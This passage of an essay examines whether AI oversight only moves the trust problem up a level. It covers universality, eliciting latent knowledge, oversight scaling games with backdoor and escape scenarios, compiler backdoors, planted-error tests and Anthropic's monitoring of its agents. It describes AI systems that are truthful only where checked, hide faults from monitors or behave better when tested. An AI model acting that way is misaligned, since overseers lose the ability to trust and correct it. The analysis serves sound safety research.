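- S: P's statements are true only in the cases that people can check.

Both predict that P will pass every check. However many checks it passes, the evidence therefore leaves the relative odds of the two hypotheses unchanged:

P(S | checks) / P(G | checks) = P(S) / P(G).

Wei Dai suggested that S could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which he thought unsafe, especially in an iterated scheme that relies on many such judgments. Even if G starts out ten times as likely as S, S still has a probability of about 9% after a million successful checks. If a scheme relied on ten independent processes with these odds, the chance that all ten were truthful throughout would be only 39%.

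Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He thought an overseer can favour G because it is the simpler hypothesis and so deserves a higher starting probability. He added that S is probably not a catastrophe in itself. A process might be unreliable on questions nobody can check but have no plan to exploit this, and it becomes catastrophic only if it is actively trying to push the system off course.

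This separates ordinary error from betrayal, but the overseer still has to tell them apart. By Christiano's account, P's output doesn't help with that, so the overseer needs some view of P's inner workings, not just more of its answers. His practical proposals include techniques for interpreting neural networks, but he wrote that none of the practical versions was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

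### Whose trust counts

Universality always depends on somebody's perspective, 𝔼. If the operator thinks of a random number and tells nobody, no overseer can dominate anything from her perspective by the strict definition, because she would trust herself over the overseer about that number. In Christiano's more realistic example, a debate judged by Alice can't be universal for him unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows.

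A reader proposed relaxing this requirement so that the overseer only has to draw the best conclusions from the information it has. Christiano found a counterexample. Suppose the operator knows which of two lines will close, while the overseer knows how long each closure would last but not which line will close. The overseer's estimate for "the closure" is then an average of its estimates for the two lines. The operator would do better to use the overseer's estimate for the line she knows will close, so she has reason not to defer to that average.

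This dependence on perspective is often harmless. Google's engineers may believe that their AI serves its users well while some users disagree, but that is true of any product. It matters more for amplified overseers, because Christiano doesn't expect HCH to be universal without something like low-bandwidth oversight, in which workers can't use everything they know. A tree of such workers can't be universal from the perspective of an unrestricted person. At best it could be universal from an *impoverished* perspective, that of someone who also lacks the knowledge the workers can't use. Christiano saw that this risks begging the question, because somebody still has to decide whether the impoverished perspective is good enough.

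One reader thought it sensible not to trust a less informed perspective than one's own by default, and noted that Christiano had given no reason to make an exception. If someone with little knowledge expects a system not to fool its overseer, the system may be unable to, or the person may know too little to see how it would.

Christiano answered with an example. Suppose he convinces you that if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect an AI to produce good outcomes. He thinks you should be fairly happy with that. The AI might cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted, but you have no particular reason to expect one. He also pointed out that anyone hoping to *prove* that an AI is safe would probably have to argue from a perspective that leaves out some of what they know, since nobody could write everything they know into a proof.

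He agreed, though, that having to argue this way was "an artifact of a deficient definition". He expected the definition to change before anyone built a system that met it. He thought a better one would refer directly to justified belief, which philosophers have struggled to define.

The chemistry example is most convincing when the missing knowledge is irrelevant to the danger, but the person must still know enough to judge that it is irrelevant. The less a person knows, the fewer reasons they have to disagree with the overseer, which makes their certificate both easier to obtain and worth less. For example, a person who had never heard of hidden backdoors might sincerely expect an overseer to cope with everything a system could do.

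Shah identifies another weakness, which applies from any perspective. The definition of universality requires people to trust the overseer's beliefs over their own, and they might do so because its arguments are convincing but invalid. Whether they should call an overseer universal therefore depends on their reasons. If they have a general argument about how the overseer works, nobody needs to follow its reasoning on each question, and its opacity matters much less. But if they simply can't think of an objection, they are assuming that its arguments haven't misled them.

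### From universal overseers to estimates of a model's behaviour

Nobody has proved that HCH is ascription universal, or that it isn't. Either proof would first need a precise account of which ascriptions are reasonable. Christiano was tentatively optimistic in 2019, but his later work moved away from trying to establish the property for HCH.

His 2020 essay *Inaccessible information* focused on knowledge that a model uses but that people can't train it to report. People can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting for her to speak. To predict well, the model may also represent what she is thinking. Nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way, so training can't easily distinguish a true answer from one that merely sounds right. The essay kept the concern behind informed oversight, but treated access to this knowledge as an open problem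 rather than something a large enough tree could be expected to provide.

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI would then predict reassuring footage, even if its internal state contained the information that the diamond was gone.

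The report looks for a way to train a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" One possible reporter translates what the model knows into plain language. Another gives the answer a human would reach from watching the video. The two give the same answer whenever humans can tell what happened, so training on human answers can't separate them. They are in the same position as hypotheses G and S.

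The report keeps the goal that people should learn whatever the model knows about the questions they ask, but it doesn't rely on an amplified human to work everything out by explicit reasoning. It considers using AI assistants to improve human understanding until it matches the model's, but objects that training might produce ways of predicting the world that human science couldn't reach with comparable resources. This objection is close to Wei Dai's worry about Ramanujan and the budget, and the report leaves the problem unsolved.

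One of ARC's researchers describes its more recent direction in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself rather than the organisation. ARC now hopes to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing the model itself, without waiting for it to happen in a test. The plan has four steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the model.
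2. Turn that structure into advice for an *estimator*, a procedure that predicts the model's average behaviour from its weights.
3. Use the estimator to calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to bring that estimate down.

ARC calls this kind of estimation *mechanistic*. ARC has no exact definition of the word, but its usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule directly addresses a process like P, which behaves well only where people check.

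An example from number theory shows the difference from ordinary sampling. Take the numbers up to 2³⁰, and score each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The aim is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, for a total of +40. A sampling estimate assumes that the rest are similar and gives an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the two cases are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 checks then reveal nothing about the others, and the estimate is

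40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimate could still be badly wrong, since nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated. ARC claims that if such an assumption fails, it fails for some structural reason, which someone could add to the estimator as advice.

ARC has an algorithm of this kind for one simple type of neural network. It estimates the network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. But the guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Handling trained models depends on turning their structure into advice for the algorithm, and an ARC researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

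ARC's reason for watching the whole of training is much like Hubinger's. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals anything beyond what it does with each input. If a model's weights could be that hard to interpret, analysing the finished model would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this by recording each new structure as it appears.

This programme drops much of what universality was meant to provide. The estimator needs to get only a few quantities right, and it doesn't answer questions in English or have all of the model's knowledge. An optional part of the plan, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is closer to the original hope because it would show whether an output looks good for the right reasons. ARC's researcher says nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now.

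The plan also needs a mathematical definition of which outcomes count as good. ARC has spent very little time on this recently, and its researcher considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. The best current ideas involve deferring to the user's future self, or to a model's guess about what an idealised version of the user would want. Either way, developers must distinguish an AI that makes the world better from one that only makes the user think the world is better.

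## Whether checking the overseer only moves the trust problem up one level

If ARC builds its estimator, people will have to trust it. They would also have to trust a universal overseer, or a second tree of workers that audits the metro operator's first one. The result is a *regress of trust*, in which each checker must itself be checked before anyone can rely on it.

### Harmful and harmless regresses

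Call the AI system C₀, its overseer C₁, whatever checks the overseer C₂, and so on. The regress is harmful if this rule holds at every level:

People can rely on Cₙ only if they can already rely on Cₙ₊₁.

If people can rely on something only after a reliable checker has checked it, they can never rely on anything. If the sequence of checkers stops somewhere, nothing checks the last one, so people can't rely on it or on anything below it. If the sequence never stops, no check is ever complete, because each level depends on the one above it.

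The regress is harmless if each level gives some support of its own, whether or not anyone goes on to check it. Suppose that one metro plan in ten has a serious flaw, and that an overseer rejects 80% of flawed plans and approves all sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it approves 900 sound ones and 20 flawed ones. The chance that an approved plan is flawed is then

20/920 ≈ 2.2%,

down from 10%. Another overseer of the same ability, making independent mistakes, would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, and one more would reduce it to about 0.09%. The operator could always order a further audit, but each is worth less than the one before, and the original approval was useful before any of them took place.

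The operator still needs evidence for the 80% figure. If she measured it by testing the overseer on plans whose flaws she already knew, the figure doesn't depend on another overseer. If her only evidence is another overseer's report, she has to trust that overseer first, and the regress becomes harmful again.

Philosophers have long discussed the same pattern in ordinary beliefs, where any reason seems to need a further reason. Foundationalists answer that some beliefs need no support from others. In oversight, a foundation might be a test so simple that people can trust it directly, such as trying the radio in the tunnel. Coherentists answer that beliefs can support one another, like words in a crossword, and several overseers might do the same by reaching one verdict in different ways. But a set of beliefs can fit together and still be false, and copies of one model will agree whether or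 not they are right. Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons, as long as a further one is available whenever someone asks. An operator who can always order another audit is in a similar position, but she still needs grounds for thinking the next audit would be good.

### Whether small steps preserve trust

In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that people dealing directly with a powerful enough black box would be lost, but he hoped they would never have to. He said people could already have an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before anyone tried to build one with an IQ of 200. Each new system would be only slightly stronger than its trusted overseer, so developers would need to preserve alignment from round to round rather than add it to a powerful system all at once.

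Smaller steps should each be safer, but halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed. As long as the risks are small, the total risk is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the risk of each. Halving the step size therefore reduces the total only if it cuts the risk of each step by more than half. Some risks may hardly depend on step size. For example, distillation might introduce a fault into the new model however similar that model is to its teacher.

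A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a trustworthy system has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and an untrustworthy system never produces one. After 50 rounds, the chance that the current system is trustworthy is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Now suppose an outside check repairs a fifth of existing failures in each round. If T[t] is the chance that the system is trustworthy after round t, then

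T[t+1] = 0.99 × T[t] + 0.2 × (1 − T[t]).

The chance stops falling at about 95% (0.2/0.21), when repairs balance new failures. Even a much weaker check makes a large difference over many rounds.

| Share of failures repaired each round | Trustworthy after 50 rounds | Trustworthy after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 13% |
| 1% | 68% | 51% |
| 5% | 84% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

The check has to come from outside the chain. If the previous round's overseer does the checking, that check is most likely to fail when the chain has already gone wrong and needs repair. The check must also be able to find every kind of failure. If a tenth of new failures are of a kind it can never find, the chance in the bottom row falls to about 91% after 50 rounds and 79% after 200, and keeps falling.

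Supporters and critics of iterated amplification could agree on this arithmetic. They disagree about whether any check regularly finds failures in systems more capable than people, including failures a system is trying to hide.

### An attempt to measure nested oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight:

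- In **Mafia**, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the Guards.
- In **Debate**, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and a Guard judges who is right.
- In **Backdoor Code**, a Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its usual tests. The Houdini must also name an input that triggers the fault, and the Guard has to recognise that the program is suspicious.
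- In **Wargames**, a Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, while a Guard plays the monitor trying to stop it. Another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

From the results, the researchers gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. With ratings E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

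A side rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for each one it loses. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

On one set of questions in Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, mainly because stronger Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no better hidden than the working ones weaker Houdinis wrote.

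Engels and colleagues estimated a whole chain's chance of success by multiplying the Guard's chances of winning at each step, then looked for the number of steps that made the result highest. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, the estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows.

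Their formula also shows when smaller steps help. Suppose, in an invented game, that the final Houdini is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability, but a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. In one step, the Guard has a 9% chance of winning. With five steps, it has a 91% chance at each and a 62% chance of winning them all. With ten steps, the chance of winning them all falls to 58%. Even against a Houdini of equal ability, the Guard loses about 3% of the time, so adding more steps eventually lowers its chance of winning every one. In games that favour the Houdini at equal ability, the researchers found that a single step appears to be best.

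The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Multiplying the chances treats the steps as independent, and the calculation includes no repair, so the whole chain fails if one step does. It also assumes that every Houdini a Guard defeats becomes a reliable Guard. The researchers tested only single steps in simple games, with models that are now old, and instructed the Houdinis to deceive rather than training them to. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any real overseer, but developers can still use the method to measure whether their oversight task favours the overseer and whether that advantage grows or shrinks as models improve.

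Engels and colleagues also propose measuring a *control half-life*, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. If each instance of nested oversight fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the half-life in rounds is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

A 1% failure rate gives 69 rounds, and a 0.1% rate gives about 693.

### Whether the first step already needs a trusted AI

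An induction also needs a sound starting point. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's scheme could produce a powerful aligned AI only if developers already had one.

He began with the scheme's appeal, which is that a perfect imitation of a good person would have only that person's properties and so would be just as safe. Systems trained on results don't have this advantage. Developers can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is harder to check that it does nothing else. It might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

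Imitating someone may be harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats a particular master is easier than building one whose play scholars can't tell from his. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would already be dangerously powerful if it could imitate people faithfully even when a million copies worked together in a strange bureaucracy.

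Developers would then have to make sure that this AI was only imitating people. If they had a method for that, Yudkowsky asked, why not use it to align a powerful AI directly? Without one, they would need a way to get honest work out of AIs they couldn't trust.

He considered training a million different predictors in the hope that at least one was honest. Developers would compare the predictions and consult a real person wherever the predictors disagreed. In his example, this needed about a million times as much computation as a single predictor and about 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, perhaps that many for each dishonest predictor.

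Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly ruin the scheme. He believed a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor might be enough, but by then he had become pessimistic about this approach for other reasons.

He also said that an imitation could be less intelligent than the person and make many mistakes, as long as it did no harmful optimization. To prevent harmful optimization, he relied on informed oversight and on methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He considered both problems hard, and said he would largely give up on the approach if either turned out to be impossible.

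The 2017 exchange centered on how capable the first model would be. Christiano expected to start with a system weaker than people, much like those that already existed. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would see no suitable starting point, because existing systems were too weak to help with amplification and any system strong enough might already be pursuing its own goals.

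Later progress has weakened half of this argument. Language models clearly can help people with subquestions, and a small one carried out a million steps of a puzzle without an error. But trust is now a more pressing problem, because models became useful before developers could reliably find out what a model is trying to do. A developer could start the induction today with an older, weaker model that people can test thoroughly, but would then need more rounds to catch up with the best systems.

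### Whether people can delegate the choice of an expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) raises a problem that would remain even if the first AI were honest. He illustrates it with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client see that the request is impossible.

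Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They might accept work that looks right but isn't, or believe that they and the AI have understood each other when they haven't. They would also struggle to choose a good expert, because telling real experts from confident impostors takes some expertise. And since they couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, they couldn't improve by trial and error.

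He extended this to the regress in a discussion of HCH. Someone who can't recognise expertise in a subject may look for another person who can, but they probably also lack the knowledge to tell who that is. Adding more levels doesn't help, because the person at the top still has to make the first choice.

A reviewer of the essay replies that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were generally false, the reviewer argues, even someone who had solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who mattered. Another commenter points out that employers routinely delegate mental work and can often judge the result. The reviewer still sees a danger in relying on an AI's explanations, because training it to explain subjects that people understand may not make its explanations reliable in subjects they don't.

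Wentworth's argument is weakest where results are easy to see. A passenger who knows nothing about aviation, for example, can still choose an airline by its accident record. The argument is strongest when someone needs to know whether an important question is missing, such as the one about the tunnel ventilation, because checking that a list contains every question that matters may be no easier than writing the list.

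One participant in the HCH discussion proposed giving the job to a hand-picked team. The team would pass the whole question to many groups rather than split it immediately, and the groups would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. The participant was fairly confident that such a team would find most of the necessary safeguards. Wentworth replied that nobody could tell by watching the team whether it had missed an important question unless they already knew the question.

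He added that the same argument applies to a person's own reasoning, since people have to use their own judgment to look for what it overlooks. If his objection showed that nobody should trust an amplified overseer, it would also show that people shouldn't trust themselves. It does show that an overseer's supporters need some reason to think the overseer would notice what they would miss.

Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more. He expects even partial knowledge to help, which makes the problem a matter of degree. Some researchers suggest a similar approach for AI, starting with alignment research that people can judge by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help with the parts that are harder to evaluate.

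### Checkers small enough to understand

Mathematics has a clear example of a regress in which checking became easier at the next level. According to the four-colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to more than a thousand cases, which a computer then checked.

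The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read through it and be convinced. Anyone who accepted it was relying on a computer, much as scientists rely on an experiment. He thought mathematicians would have to change their idea of proof to call the result a theorem.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof using Coq, a program that requires every step of a proof to follow from fixed logical rules. A small part of Coq, its kernel, checks all the steps. The proof is still too long for a person to survey in detail, but people no longer have to read it to trust the result. They need to trust the kernel, which is much smaller, and understand the statement of the theorem.

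A proof checker works equally well whether or not the proof's author is honest. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, many of them with proofs in Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq. Readers can check those proofs without knowing how the model found them or what it was trying to do. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

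Formal proofs also avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the kernel checks every step. But someone has to write the proof out in full, which may be impossible for the conclusions people most want an overseer to judge.

Some assumptions also remain unchecked. The kernel could contain a bug, as could the compiler that builds it or the hardware that runs it. More importantly, no kernel can check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A proof that the old signals will be working by 02:00 if restoring them takes four hours wouldn't establish that the job takes four hours, or that "the signals are working" covers everything the operator means by "safe".

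### Independent cross-checks

The compiler, which translates the *source code* that programmers write into the *binary* that a computer runs, is a more serious worry than it may seem. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how someone could hide a backdoor in a compiler so that no amount of reading source code would reveal it.

The attacker first changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker then makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a new compiler. After that, the attacker can delete every trace from the source code. Programmers who read the source and recompile it will get another corrupted compiler, because the corrupted binary does the compiling.

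This is close to the fear about iterated amplification. Each generation helps make the next, and a fault can survive every round even if people inspect everything they can read.

David A. Wheeler developed a test called *diverse double-compiling*. In a simple case, where the suspect compiler was built by compiling its own source code, the test works as follows:

1. Use an unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. Call the result X.
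2. Use X to compile the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

X may contain very different machine code from the suspect compiler, but if neither has been tampered with, they should produce the same output from the same source code. Y should therefore be identical to the suspect binary. If they differ and there is no innocent explanation, such as a date stored in the file, someone may have tampered with the compiler.

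The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to fool the test. Two compilers that nobody fully trusts can therefore provide good evidence together, which is roughly what coherentists hope for. The test doesn't check the source code itself, so people still have to read it to make sure nobody wrote a backdoor there openly.

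Differences between two amplified overseers don't prove that anyone tampered with either, because honest models trained separately will have different weights and word their answers differently. If two overseers agree, they may share the same mistakes. Cross-checks should work best on questions with one definite answer and between systems with little shared history.

### Planted errors and inspection of the model

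People can also test an overseer on cases where they know the answer because they planted the error themselves. The metro operator could take plans that engineers have already approved, introduce one dangerous mistake into each, and count how many the overseer catches.

The number of tests limits what she can learn. If the overseer catches all n planted errors, the highest miss rate q that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

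(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

After 300 perfect results, the overseer might still miss 1% of such errors, and after 3,000 it might miss 0.1%.

Planted errors can include ones that people could not find on their own, because planting an error is often easier than finding one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini names an input that triggers the fault, so a person can run the program and confirm that the fault is real. A powerful model could plant errors in the same way to test an overseer on work that no person could review. But if the developers don't trust that model, they have to consider that it may plant only errors it expects the overseer to catch.

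In one discussion of such tests, a critic called them oversight with an "epicycle", after the extra circles that astronomers added to old models of the planets. If the overseer needs overseeing, the critic asked, why not oversee its overseer as well? A researcher proposing the tests replied that the tests measure how good the overseer is rather than adding another judge to assess each action. This is a good reply to the regress objection because the tests' known answers don't depend on a further overseer's opinion. The researcher acknowledged that good average performance doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

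Planted errors reveal little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. They are also less useful if the overseer can recognise a test and behaves better during it.

Inspecting the overseer's internal activity might show that it recognises a test or knows about an error it hasn't reported, but people have to interpret what they find. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its proposed action. Interpretability tools correctly show that the model isn't planning to deceive anyone and is only working out which text usually follows such a question. The person's boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy, although the model never considered whether people would be happy.

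The tools in this example worked, but the boss checked only for deception and forgot that an answer can be worthless without being deceptive. Automatic classifiers of internal activity have a related weakness, because developers usually train them on labelled examples. To train one to recognise when a model is hiding an error, they need known cases of a model doing so. They may have to create those cases by planting errors, and the classifier may then miss concealment that produces different internal activity.

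### Claude's ratings of its own role in research

AI companies already have to decide how far to trust AI systems' judgments about other AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

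*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area the company measured.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic produced these figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge then rated the level of automation.

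A separate judge helps if Claude made a random mistake during the investigation, but the judge is also a version of Claude and may share the same blind spots. IT之家's account mentions no comparison with independent human ratings of the same tasks. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

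Another Anthropic study, on its programming tool Claude Code, included a partial check of a model's judgments. A model read records of work sessions and classified what each one was for, and Anthropic compared the classifications with data that its software had recorded automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions classified as writing or changing code, the data showed changes to code. This is good evidence that those labels were usually right, and it doesn't depend on another model's opinion. The index would be harder to check this way, because no automatic record shows whether a person or Claude "led" a piece of research.

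The company's monitoring of its AI agents raises the question of trust more directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Raj reports that each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand. If these figures describe the same transcripts, the system reviewed between 50 and 100 million a week, and people saw about one in every one or two million.

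Those 50 cases can show whether the monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses something serious. To estimate that, people could also read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and found no problem, the monitor might still be missing problems in up to 0.1% of the rest, or 50,000 to 100,000 transcripts a week. Planting errors would test for rare problems more efficiently, at least for the kinds people know how to plant.

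Outside reviewers can add a check that doesn't depend on the company's models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail they asked for. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. So although asking staff to rate the tasks in the index would provide a useful comparison, their ratings could be wrong too.

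In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, and METR reports that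 much of it had several plausible interpretations.
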